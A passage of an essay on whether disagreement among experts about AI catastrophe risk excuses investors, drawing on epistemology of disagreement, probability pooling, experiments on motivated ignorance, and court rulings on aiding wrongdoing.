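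Neither view tells people to have no opinion. Some conciliatory philosophers, such as Richard Feldman, say that equals who disagree should suspend judgement, and a defender of the excuse could quote them. But Feldman treats belief as a matter of yes or no, which Kelly points out is too crude for the equal weight view. If an agnostic who gives God's existence a 50% chance meets an atheist who gives it 10%, splitting the difference leaves both at 30%. Most people would call that being undecided, but it is a definite degree of confidence that a person can act on.

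The steadfast view also does little to help most investors, because it applies to people who have weighed the evidence well. If LeCun has done that, he may be entitled to stay below 1% whatever his colleagues think. A fund manager who has never studied the question has no assessment of his own to keep, and has to decide how much to trust LeCun.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who has no time to become an expert can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He suggests looking at five things: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

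Novices can't check most of what experts say to support their conclusions, but Goldman thinks novices can sometimes learn from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence that the first has more expertise, even if the novice can't tell whether the answers are correct. Quick, polished answers are weaker evidence, because a skilled debater can give them without knowing more.

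Both sides of the argument about AI still have replies to each other, as the eight-week project in the previous section showed, but outsiders can follow some of the disputed points. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which compares the arguments of opposing experts including LeCun, identifies one such point as whether the countermeasures that controlled the dangers of past technologies would also work for a failure that gives no second chance. An investor can notice whether a sceptic has an answer to that without understanding neural networks.

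Counting heads is less useful than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's opinion. Less obviously, followers can add nothing even if they sometimes disagree. Suppose that an expert, X, believes a claim and that a colleague, Y, agrees. Y's agreement should raise your confidence by an amount that depends on this ratio:

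P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is false)

If you start out 20% confident in a claim, and expert X is three times as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false, learning that X believes it should raise your confidence to 43%. If expert Y is as reliable as X and reached the same view independently, you should go to 69%. If Y is just echoing X, and would agree with X 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio for Y's agreement is 1 and you should stay at 43%.

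Goldman thinks people in the same field very often influence one another or share an influence. So the 59 people who gave estimates at the 2026 summit are not 59 independent sources of alarm. The same goes for machine-learning researchers who have never looked into the danger and have picked up their colleagues' opinion that it is science fiction.

Credentials show that established experts think someone has mastered their field, which helps only if the field has real expertise to master. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals have much less expertise than their many credentials suggest. Nobody has a degree in predicting AI catastrophe. A prize for work on neural networks is evidence that the winner understands how to build them. Safety researchers know more about the arguments for loss of control, but Field found that the most worried respondents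 knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. Hardly anyone in 2001 could check a prediction that an eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. If someone's predictions like this keep coming true, a novice can tell that the person knows something. Novices can't check predictions of human extinction this way, and shorter-term forecasts are a poor substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute re-examined its 2022 tournament and found no meaningful relationship between how accurate experts' near-term forecasts had been and how likely they thought extinction was. Members of the public who had made better near-term forecasts did tend to give lower risks, which slightly supports the sceptics.

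So these tests don't clearly favor one side. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and argues for giving up on the kind of solution Goldman wanted. If that's right, investors can't tell which experts to believe, but they still have an estimate, as the earlier example of the 3% risk showed.

### Turning two camps into one number

Suppose half the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and half put it at 20%, and that an investor has no reason to trust one half more than the other. Combining the estimates into one number is called pooling, and there are two common ways to do it. The simplest is to take the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average:

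(0.1% + 20%) / 2 ≈ 10%

The other way is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability *p* divided by 1 − *p*, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4 and a 0.1% chance is odds of 1 to 999. For two estimates, multiply the odds together, take the square root, and turn the result back into a probability:

√(1/999 × 1/4) ≈ 1/63, and 1 / (1 + 63) ≈ 1.6%

The two methods' results differ by a factor of more than six, but even the lower one is about 16 times the sceptics' figure of 0.1%. An investor can reach 0.1% only by giving the worried experts no weight.

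Averaging makes sense if one group is right, the other is wrong, and the investor doesn't know which. For example, two engineers might inspect a balcony before a party and disagree because one of them misread the plans, with one giving it a 20% chance of collapsing and the other 0.1%. If each is equally likely to have made the mistake, the chance of collapse is about 10% and the party should move indoors. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone in much the same position as an investor, who knows nothing about a subject, hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and can't tell whom to trust. Averaging gives 5.5%, while the geometric method gives about 3.2%.

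Averaging almost ignores how confident the sceptics are. If they said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the average would still be 10%. That would be a mistake if the sceptics were so confident because they had found a good reason to rule out a catastrophe. The geometric method's estimate would fall from 1.6% to 0.05%. If everyone learns something new and agrees how strongly it counts, the geometric method also gives the same result whether you pool before the news or after it, which isn't true of averaging. And it has been more accurate than averaging on hundreds of forecasting questions whose answers are now known, though few of those questions involved such extreme disagreement and none involved the end of humanity.

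The geometric method has the opposite fault, because low estimates pull it down too easily. If one expert says exactly zero, as seven people did in the 2022 tournament, the pooled figure is zero whatever everyone else thinks.

It isn't obvious which method suits AI. If some experts picture advanced AI as a tool and others as an agent, and only one picture can be right, the investor should average, as with the balcony. If the experts have already listened to one another and allowed for the chance that they are wrong, the geometric method is more attractive. Both methods also assume that the experts have roughly the same evidence. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease, and two doctors run independent tests on the same patient, each of which alone would raise the chance of disease to 20%. Together the tests raise it to about 86%, while any average of the doctors' estimates would be 20%.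 Most evidence about AI catastrophe is public, so this problem matters less here, but some worried experts have worked with systems that outsiders haven't seen.

### Where the threshold falls

A pooled figure still has to be compared with the risk threshold. In the example, the result depends heavily on where the threshold is:

| Threshold | At 0.1% (sceptics) | At 1.6% (geometric) | At 10% (average) | At 20% (worried) |
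| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0.5% | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5% | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 15% | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| 25% | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |

If the threshold is 0.05% or 25%, the experts' disagreement makes no difference. If it is 0.5%, half the experts would consider funding the company acceptable, but an investor who gives both halves equal weight should think funding it is wrong, whichever way they pool the estimates. The pooling method changes the answer only for thresholds between 1.6% and 10%.

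Investors don't have to give both groups equal weight. Someone who has applied Goldman's tests and come away more impressed by the sceptics can lean towards them. The next table shows how much weight the worried experts need before the pooled figure reaches the threshold:

| Threshold | Weight needed when averaging | Weight needed with the geometric method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 2% | 29% |
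| 5% | 25% | 72% |

With a threshold of 0.5%, an investor who averages has to be more than 98% confident that the sceptics are right to conclude that the company's risk is acceptable. Nothing in the arguments, credentials or track records comes close to justifying that confidence. An investor who uses the geometric method and accepts a 5% threshold could lean towards the worried experts and still think the risk acceptable. But this investor is now claiming that the company is probably doing nothing wrong, rather than that nobody knows, and needs to defend both the threshold and the method.

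Investors are badly placed to choose the risk threshold, since they profit from a high one. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines the threshold as the total risk that society is willing to accept, and argues that regulators should set it through a democratic process, as they do in other dangerous industries. The paper reports no known case of an AI developer openly stating such a limit. Developers set one implicitly when they decide which safeguards to adopt, and outsiders mostly can't tell what it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's safety policy 4% for how well it set a limit. The company had ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the term.

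According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), US aviation guidance is that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a plane that never landed would fly for over 100,000 years, on average, before it had such a failure. This figure can't be copied for AI, because the possible loss and the possible benefit are both much larger, and because airline passengers choose to fly. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards. Investors can learn from these thresholds when a company will act, but not how much danger will remain afterwards.

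Many companies also measure marginal risk, the risk they add to some baseline, but they disagree on the baseline. Measuring this way can hide a large total risk. If ten companies each add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, each passes a 0.5% threshold, but together they add about 2 percentage points. An investor who owns shares in several of them can hardly rely on each company's separate pass.

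### The reply that the numbers are too soft

A defender of the excuse can say that all this arithmetic is false precision. When experts rated AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they differed most over how probable catastrophic outcomes were. They also disagreed more about dangers such as misalignment, which have no track record from which to calculate how often they happen. Christensen mentions that when the evidence is thin, the rational attitude may be a range rather than a single number. On this approach, an investor should put the chance somewhere between 0.1% and 20% and refuse to pool the experts' estimates. Because a threshold of 0.5% falls inside that range, the investor then has no verdict on whether the company is doing wrong.

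This is a better argument than "experts disagree", and nobody should put much trust in the difference between 1.6% and 1.7%. But the conclusions hold even if the estimates are very imprecise. If the worried experts' 20% could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, the average lies between about 2.5% and 20%, and the geometric figure between 0.7% and 2.5%, all above 0.5%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly says that nobody has access to an objective probability but that experts' subjective estimates are still useful for deciding what to do.

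An investor who sticks to the range also can't say that the risk is acceptable, only that it might be, because the range includes 20%. That puts them in the position of Guerrero's Douglas, who didn't know whether the pig mattered and killed it anyway. Besides, investors act on uncertain estimates all the time. Nobody has a reliable base rate for whether a company will invent a new kind of machine and earn a trillion dollars from it, but venture funds still form an opinion.

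The reply would be much stronger with evidence that the high estimates are too high. The experiment in which a different answer format led people to give far lower estimates of extinction risk is evidence of that kind. If its result also held for AI researchers, investors would have a good reason to side with the sceptics. Disagreement alone doesn't give them one, because the sceptics' 0.1% is as uncertain as the 20%.

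### Doubt that somebody paid for

Goldman's remaining test is whether the experts have something to gain. He cites research finding that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may arise because companies fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Still, a novice who knows only that one expert has a stake in the answer and the other doesn't should trust the second more.

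The tobacco industry shows how far interested parties can distort what looks like an open scientific question. In January 1954, after research had linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. They claimed there was no proof that smoking caused the disease and promised to fund research. For decades afterwards, they funded and publicised scientists who questioned the link. A 1969 document from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson contains the phrase "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking.

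Much of the apparent disagreement among experts about second-hand smoke came from people with links to the tobacco industry. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles, of which 37% concluded that breathing other people's smoke was not harmful. Of the 31 reviews by people with industry links, 29 reached this conclusion, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

Goldman's ratio for the guru's followers explains why the industry's reviews deserve so little weight. A cigarette company will pay for doubt about second-hand smoke whether or not the smoke is dangerous, so the doubt is almost no evidence about the danger. A reader who can't assess the arguments therefore shouldn't give those 29 reviews the same weight as the others. The reviewers could still be right, and a good argument is still good if a cigarette company paid for it.

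A tobacco investor in the 1960s could truthfully say that experts disagreed, but much of the disagreement came from the companies whose shares he owned. The same could be true of AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) observes that political leaders have often deferred to an AI expert community in which computer scientists overlap with technology executives and think tank researchers.

Commercial interest doesn't seem to explain much of the doubt about catastrophic AI risk. Field's survey asked people how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. People working in industry averaged 3.57 and academics averaged 3.27, so industry staff were only slightly more sceptical, though industry has more to lose from alarm. The comparison is crude, because the sample included fewer than 20 people from industry and some academics take money from AI companies too.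 But if the AI industry's interests had created this disagreement, as the tobacco industry's did over smoking, academics should have been much more worried than industry staff.

The safety researchers in the survey averaged 1.57, so they were the outliers, and they have interests too. They chose their careers because they were worried, and their funding depends on other people being worried. AI companies can also gain from warnings, which make their products sound powerful and may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. An investor who discounts tobacco scientists because of their interests has to discount these warnings too. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what laypeople should do when every expert may be biased or have interests that conflict with theirs, and whether that situation is hopeless.

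Investors can still learn something from experts who disagree about AI, because some of them speak against their own interests. Safety researchers who think the danger is small and engineers at AI companies who think it is large are more informative than colleagues who think the opposite, especially when an engineer resigns to say so. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew wide attention to researchers' risk estimates of 10%, 20% or more, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Resigning means losing a salary but can also bring fame, so it isn't proof of sincerity.

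Investors have interests too, and some spend money to influence the debate, for instance by funding political campaigns against AI regulation. Doubt about AI risk does not excuse an investor who helped pay to spread it, even if it excuses others who heard the same arguments but did not help spread them.

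## Experiments on doubt as an excuse for self-interest

An investor who has never paid to spread doubt about AI risk may still find the doubt useful, because a danger is easier to ignore when nobody can estimate it. A doubt is motivated when a person holds it at least partly because it suits them. Motivated doubt can still be sincere, since people talk themselves into convenient opinions. Asking investors why they are unsure therefore wouldn't reveal whether their doubt is motivated. Economists test for motivated doubt by keeping the uncertainty the same, changing who gains from it, and seeing whether people treat it differently.

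### Choosing not to look

The best-known experiment is by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. One player, whom economists call the dictator, chose between two options that also fixed what an anonymous stranger would receive. The game had two versions:

| | Version 1: interests conflict | Version 2: interests agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | Dictator $6, stranger $1 | Dictator $6, stranger $5 |
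| Option B | Dictator $5, stranger $5 | Dictator $5, stranger $1 |

According to *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013), 74% of dictators who knew they were playing version 1 chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more. Other dictators knew only that the two versions were equally likely. They could click a button to find out for free which one they were playing, but 44% didn't, and 86% of those took the $6. Among the dictators in this second group who were in fact playing version 1, only 37% chose B.

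About a quarter of participants needed no excuse and took the extra dollar even when they knew what it cost the stranger, like an investor who would have bought the shares whatever the danger. The more troubling group would have been fair if they had known, but preferred not to find out. This is wilful ignorance, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a troubling fact that one suspects, and the law has its own tests for it.

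Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the experiment to check whether dictators had avoided clicking only because it was a nuisance. Their dictators had to open one of two folders, "reveal" or "do not reveal", so both choices took the same effort, and the experimenters couldn't see who chose what. Of these dictators, 53% opened the "do not reveal" folder, and everyone who did so took the larger payment. Fair choices in version 1 fell from 78% to 22%. But only 54 students took part, half of them as dictators, so each of those last two percentages is based on about nine people.

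Many studies taken together give stronger evidence of a smaller effect. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, pools 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% avoided information that they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received the information, less than half the 37-point drop in the original experiment. So if 100 people can avoid the information, about 40 do, but only about 16 behave worse as a result. Most of those who avoid it would probably have made the same choice if they had known.

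People also stay ignorant for other reasons. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews 14 studies in which the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%. Some participants weren't paying attention, and a few avoided the information so that they wouldn't be tempted to be selfish. Studies of Norwegians and of charitable donations found no effect. Far fewer people stay ignorant when the information appears unless they decline it. But laziness can't be the whole explanation, because people readily ask for the information when ignorance no longer gives them an excuse to be selfish.

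According to the same review, people avoid information more when it is expensive to get, when being fair costs more, and when the selfish choice is unlikely to hurt anyone. All three conditions fit AI investors, because studying the risk takes time, turning down a sought-after company may mean giving up a fortune, and on most estimates a catastrophe is unlikely.

### Uncertainty that nobody can remove

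Investors can't click a button to find out whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, studied risks that people could do nothing about. Exley recruited 100 Stanford undergraduates and first found out how much the American Red Cross would have to receive for each of them to give up $10. The median answer was $16. The students then valued lottery tickets with varying chances of paying nothing. Some tickets paid the student $10, and others paid the Red Cross the amount that student had treated as equal to $10.

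A 5% chance that a Red Cross ticket would pay nothing reduced its value to students by 8% when they compared it with certain money for the Red Cross, and by 32% when they compared it with certain money for themselves. On average, they preferred to keep any amount above about $6.80 rather than give the Red Cross a 95% chance of a sum they had valued at $10. Reducing the $10 by 5% to account for the risk would have made the ticket worth $9.50.

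When students had to choose between themselves and the charity, a 50% chance that a ticket would pay nothing reduced the value they placed on a Red Cross ticket by 60%, but on their own ticket by only 40%. When there was no such conflict, it reduced both values by about half.

These figures come from 57 students. Exley left out one whose answers were inconsistent and 42 who wouldn't give up $10 even if the Red Cross got $30, though including those 42 makes the effect larger. The pattern was the same in a smaller study where the money went to another student. Students who used risk as an excuse were also more likely to avoid information in a version of Dana's game, so some people seem more prone to making excuses than others.

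Investors in AI companies already act on rough forecasts of profits. If they dismiss forecasts of catastrophe for being rough, they seem to be doing what Exley's students did. An investor who distrusts both kinds of forecast is more plausibly an honest sceptic.

Spiekermann mentions a more charitable reading, which he developed with Weiss, that some people may sincerely think fairness demands less of them when they aren't sure what their choice will do. If so, they aren't hypocrites, and their view resembles the excuse's premise that only a knowing contributor is complicit. This could explain why some dictators didn't click. It fits Exley's results less well, because students also favoured their own risky tickets over certain money for the Red Cross, when they had no doubt about what the charity would get.

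Exley's students also knew the odds, and AI investors don't. In *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, Haisley and Weber (2010) studied ambiguous risks, whose probabilities are unknown. People usually dislike these more than risks with known odds. In this experiment, dictators chose between a fairly even split and an unfair one, which gave the other person less and made that person's payment depend on a lottery. Dictators chose the unfair split more often when the lottery's odds were unknown than when they knew it had a 50% chance of paying out, treating the unknown odds as favorable to the other person.

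An investor can use "nobody knows the odds" as an excuse in the same way. If estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from 0.1% to 20%, an investor who profits from AI might find the range reassuring, though people exposed to the danger might find it alarming.

The dictators seem to have believed what suited them. In the working paper *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness*, Haisley and Weber (2005) report that dictators kept their optimistic view of the unknown odds even when they could earn money by judging accurately. The bias disappeared when the experimenters held them to the opinion of ambiguity they had formed before they had a reason to like it. So an investor's view of AI risk before being offered shares is better evidence of their real opinion than the view they reach during the deal.

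### Adjusting the standard

Investors can also accept the estimates of danger but find room for doubt about how much risk a company may impose (*t* in the first section). Spiekermann describes two experiments in which people adjusted their idea of what is fair.

In an experiment by James Konow, every participant stuffed ten letters into envelopes. The experimenter credited dictators, who would later divide the money, with 55 to 75 cents a letter and other people with 25 to 45 cents, and told everyone that the difference was arbitrary. Dictators then divided the joint earnings with a partner and kept 59% on average. Afterwards, they divided money between two strangers whose credits matched their own and their partner's. They had nothing to gain this time, but 39% still favoured the stranger with the higher credits (leaving out people whose choices didn't fit the theory). People who had never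 divided money for themselves split the strangers' money equally. The favouritism could come partly from sympathy for someone in the same position, but it looks as if dictators invented a principle to justify taking more and then applied it to other people.

In the other experiment, by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, a proposer could offer a receiver an equal split of $10, keep $8 and give $2, or toss a coin to decide between those two splits. Most proposers and receivers thought the equal split was fair and the $8–$2 split unfair. But 81% of proposers thought the coin toss was fair, compared with 51% of receivers. Proposers also guessed that 76% of receivers would call it fair.

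The coin toss resembles the disputed part of an AI investment because one side gains from a risk the other side bears. Someone who stands to gain may set *t* too high without noticing and overestimate how many of the people at risk would agree.

### When the choice is an investment

Most people in these dictator games were students dividing small sums, and few had ever invested professionally. Experiments that use investments suggest that people care about harm when they can see it. *The Moral Preferences of Investors* (2024), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes an online experiment in which people bid for shares in invented companies, some of which gave away part of their profits. People would pay more for shares in companies that did more good, but they didn't pay extra when the good deed depended on their buying the share. They seem to have cared more about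 owning a good company than about making a difference. If so, doubt about whether a company does harm can make people more comfortable owning its shares, even though it makes no one safer.

Duchêne, Nguyen-Huu and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-return trade-offs in the context of environmental impact*, compared 190 finance professionals in Casablanca with 279 students in France. Each person divided a budget between two assets 35 times. When participants put money in a "green" asset, the experimenters donated to a reforestation group, and when they put money in a "brown" one, the experimenters donated to an association of oil and gas producers. One professional in ten was paid, receiving about €217 on average, while every student received about €13.

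In the simplest choice, an ordinary asset returned 15% and a brown one 20%, both without risk. On average, people put 61% of their money into the ordinary asset, giving up profit to avoid doing harm. They were less willing to give up profit to do good, and put only 43% into a green asset that returned 10% when the ordinary one returned 15%. When the investments were riskier, they looked for higher returns and gave up some of the environmental benefit.

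Professionals behaved much like students, and if anything slightly better. Students put about seven percentage points less into green assets than professionals did. The gap of about two points for brown assets could be chance. So professionals don't seem to be unusually callous about harm, although the two groups also differed in country and pay. But Duchêne and colleagues told everyone which asset funded whom, so their results don't show whether professionals would use doubt as an excuse if they had the chance.

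Staffieri, Colasante and Morone (2025), in *Cognitive Dissonance and Information Avoidance in Sustainable Investment Decisions*, tested whether investors avoid learning which investment is greener, though all 136 participants were students. They made 24 choices between investments that differed in their returns and in their chances of paying for carbon offsets. One group saw all the information. The other groups had to press a button to learn which investment was greener. Depending on the group, pressing it slightly reduced their return, gave the wrong answer a quarter of the time, or did both.

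People made fewer sustainable choices when the information was costly or unreliable, and many didn't ask for it. Even students with strong environmental views became more selfish. Sustainable choices also fell as the alternative became more profitable. Some of this is reasonable, since information is worth less if it costs money or may be wrong. But information that is right three times in four is still useful, especially when it is free.

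Real investors can be selective about evidence too. Nagy and Erdős, in *Climate Attitudes and Asymmetric Belief Updating in Sustainable Investments*, gave 492 Hungarian investors good or bad news about the returns on a green portfolio. Those with weak green attitudes were more likely to revise their estimates after bad news than after good news. The news was about returns, not harm to other people, so the study shows only that investors' attitudes can affect which evidence they take into account.

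### From the laboratory to an investor

The worst outcome in Dana's experiment was that a stranger got $1 instead of $5. Someone who won't click a button to prevent that might still read a long report about human extinction. But a dictator gave up only a dollar to be fair, and people become more selfish as fairness gets more expensive. Both the possible harm and the temptation are far larger for an AI investor, and no experiment has tested which would affect behavior more.

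Looking also resolves less doubt in real life, because Dana's button revealed the whole truth, whereas an investor who spends a month reading about AI risk will still be unsure. An investor who skips the reading is therefore less at fault than a dictator who skips the click, but is still at fault if the reading would have raised their estimate of the risk from "negligible" to "a few per cent".

Some investors may avoid thinking about AI risk because it frightens them. Balietti, Budjan and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Perceived Efficacy of Taking Action*, offered people in India information about how much air pollution shortens lives in their district. People remembered the information better if the researchers had first strengthened their belief that they could do something about the pollution. An investor who feels powerless to prevent a catastrophe might likewise avoid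 thinking about it, even without a profit motive, but the people at risk would be no better off.

Investors also make decisions among peers, and Spiekermann points out that a biased belief is much easier to keep when all of one's peers share it. A partner at a venture fund may hear the same doubts from colleagues, rival funds and the company's founders, all of whom stand to gain from the same deal. *Heads in the Sand* (Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo, 2025) presents a model in which one person's choice to stay ignorant can make others more likely to do the same.

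These experiments don't show that investors' doubt about AI risk is mistaken, since an opinion can be both convenient and correct. They also don't show that any particular investor's doubt is motivated by self-interest. In the average experiment, 60% of people looked at the information, and many of the rest would have behaved the same if they had looked.

The experiments do undermine the idea that sincerity settles whether doubt is an excuse. An investor can sincerely think the danger is too uncertain to judge, but think so because of the money. If they don't notice this, Rosen's view would still excuse them, since they never knowingly did wrong. FitzPatrick would ask whether we could reasonably expect better, and most people do look when looking is easy, which suggests that we could. To find out whether an investor's doubt was motivated, we would need to know what they read, what they declined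 to read, and what they thought of the danger before they had a deal to lose.

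## Court cases on financiers' knowledge and divided expert opinion

Courts often have to decide whether someone's doubt was honest. They can question a company's staff under oath and make it hand over its emails, then decide whether it knew enough to be liable for another party's wrong, or whether disagreement within a profession excuses it. Judgments are a good test of any principle about ignorance because a judge has to reach a verdict on detailed facts and give reasons for it. Law isn't a reliable guide to morality, though, because judges also want rules that are easy to apply and don't invite endless lawsuits, and laws differ between countries.

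### A burglar's bookkeeper and three social networks

On 1 January 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a US statute that allows suits against anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance" to such an attack. The family argued that ISIS had recruited and raised money on the platforms for years, and that the companies knew this and did too little to stop it.

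In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the family had adequately alleged that the companies knew they were playing some part in ISIS's activities, but still ruled unanimously for the companies.

To decide what "aids and abets" means, the Court started from a 1983 case about Bernard Welch, a burglar who killed Michael Halberstam during a break-in. Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, had lived with him for five years. She kept the books for the stolen goods, had his customers make out cheques to her and falsified her tax returns. She wasn't at the scene and may not have known about the killing, but the judges held her liable for it. They reasoned that she knew she was helping with some kind of property crime, that her help was important to it, and that violence is a foreseeable risk of burglary.

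The Supreme Court found that in cases like this, the slighter or more remote the help, the stronger the evidence a plaintiff needs that the helper meant to take part in the wrong. A court can infer that intent more easily if the help was "direct and extraordinary". The platforms' help was remote because they gave ISIS the same service they gave billions of other people, and the family didn't allege that the gunman had ever used it.

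Lepora and Goodin's formula is similar in that it multiplies responsibility by contribution. But under the formula, someone who contributes a little gets a little blame, whereas a court must find a defendant either liable or not liable. A very small contribution therefore often leads to no liability, even if the helper knew a good deal.

Most of the Court's reasons for protecting the platforms would also protect savers who hold index funds, and probably the bank that runs an AI company's payroll. The justices cited an earlier court's worry that banks would otherwise be liable for all their customers' crimes just for carrying out routine transactions. A fund that leads a financing round is in a different position, because its help is neither routine nor open to everyone. The Alassafs also accused Google of sharing advertising revenue with ISIS, but that claim failed because they didn't say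 how much, and it could have been as little as $50. A plaintiff suing over a $30 billion financing round could state the amount.

The Court also left room for a seller of ordinary goods to be liable because the goods are so dangerous. Its example was a drug distributor that mailed far more morphine than normal to an illicit operation. A helper also doesn't need to know every detail of the plan. Someone who helps intruders break into a building at night can be liable if the intruders accidentally burn it down with torches they lit to see by.

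The break-in was unlawful, though, and training an AI model isn't, so the burned building is a good parallel only for someone who already accepts that the company's conduct is wrong. Tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, also requires an actual injury. If a company risked everyone's lives and nobody was hurt, its investors would owe no damages, though they might still have helped to do something wrong, like a friend who lends a car to a drunk driver who gets home safely.

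### Reckless help with fraud

Central Bank of Denver was the trustee for $26 million of bonds that paid for public works at a Colorado property development. The land was supposed to be worth enough to protect the bondholders. In 1988 an underwriter warned the bank that the developer's valuation of the land looked out of date, and the bank's own appraiser thought it optimistic and suggested an independent review. The bank and the developer agreed to postpone the review until six months after the next bonds went on sale. The issuer defaulted before the review was finished.

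Critics accuse AI investors of something similar, since the bank had a specific warning and put off looking into it until after the deal. But in 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that private investors couldn't sue anyone for merely aiding a securities fraud, so the bank won. The following year Congress let the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, sue people who aided a fraud, but only if they did so "knowingly". A banker who had seen alarming signs and asked no questions could argue that he hadn't actually known.

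The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that followed the crash of 2008, removed that defense in 2010 by adding the words "or recklessly". The regulator no longer has to prove that a banker knew about the fraud if it can prove that he recklessly disregarded the danger of one, but private investors still can't sue.

In effect, Congress adopted for fraud the liability for reckless help that Kadish defended in theory. He thought such liability would not stop ordinary business, and the American experience is consistent with that, because banks are still arranging record share sales sixteen years later. The change was modest, however, since fraud is already illegal and a public agency decides which cases to bring. Judges in securities cases also tend to reserve the word "reckless" for extreme departures from ordinary care. A banker who had a respectable opinion that the deal was sound would have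 a good defence, and an AI investor with a file of sceptical essays might claim the same one.

### A bank that should have known

In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate US sanctions against Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Sudanese refugees then sued it. They alleged that from 1997 the bank had been the Sudanese government's main route to US dollars, and that the government used its oil revenue to pay for a campaign of killing, rape and torture.

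In *Kashef et al v. BNP Paribas SA et al* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York applied Swiss law because the bank had handled most of the transactions in Geneva. Under the Swiss Code of Obligations, an accomplice is liable if he "consciously assisted" the wrongdoer and knew or should have known that his help served an unlawful act. Judge Alison Nathan had to decide what this meant, and the experts disagreed. Vito Roberto, a Swiss law professor who testified for the bank, said that an accomplice must help deliberately and that even knowledge isn't enough. Franz Werro, a professor who testified for the refugees suing the bank, said that negligence is enough.

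To settle the disagreement, Judge Nathan looked at the Swiss cases that the experts relied on. Roberto's main authority used the French word *consciemment*, which he had translated as "deliberately" rather than "consciously", and the same paragraph also covered people who could have prevented the harm by paying attention. In another case, drunken soldiers held a shooting contest in a hotel garden and a stray bullet hit a guest in the eye. The Swiss court held the innkeeper liable even though he may not have known about the contest. Roberto also admitted that some of the requirements on his list were his own view of how judges should apply the law. Judge Nathan preferred Werro, partly because the Swiss Supreme Court had cited his work on this provision.

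So she settled a dispute between experts roughly as Goldman recommends to novices, by checking how well each side's arguments held up and what other experts thought of them. This was easier for her than it would be for an investor, because she had legal training and could read the cases.

She ruled that the refugees only had to show that the bank had been negligent about where its help was going. The facts they alleged would show more than negligence. They said that senior staff had called events in Sudan a "human catastrophe" and the bank's business there a "dirty little secret", and that the bank had removed Sudanese names from its paperwork to avoid detection. At that stage of the case, the judge had to assume that these allegations were true.

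The case reached a jury in October 2025. According to a summary of a pre-trial order in Midpage's *Kashef v. BNP Paribas SA* (2025), the test still included "constructive knowledge", meaning what a person should have known. The jury found the bank liable and awarded three refugees $20.75 million. Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to throw out the verdict in January 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *BNP Paribas Loses Bid to Throw Out $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026), and the bank appealed. More than 20,000 other refugees are waiting on the result.

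The verdict may be overturned on appeal. In its brief to the appeal court, the Government of Switzerland (2026) argues that the transactions were lawful in Switzerland, that the judge should have let the jury hear this, and that he gave the jury the wrong instructions about conscious assistance and knowledge. The US government has also filed a brief supporting the bank. On its web page *Sudan Litigation* (2025), BNP Paribas maintains that it provided routine services for trade in goods such as cotton, oil and grain, and that these didn't cause the refugees' injuries. Human rights groups have replied that financing international crimes is illegal under Swiss law, according to ECCHR (2026), one of the groups. The appeal was still open on 30 August, when BNP Paribas (2026) announced that it would soon file its last written reply.

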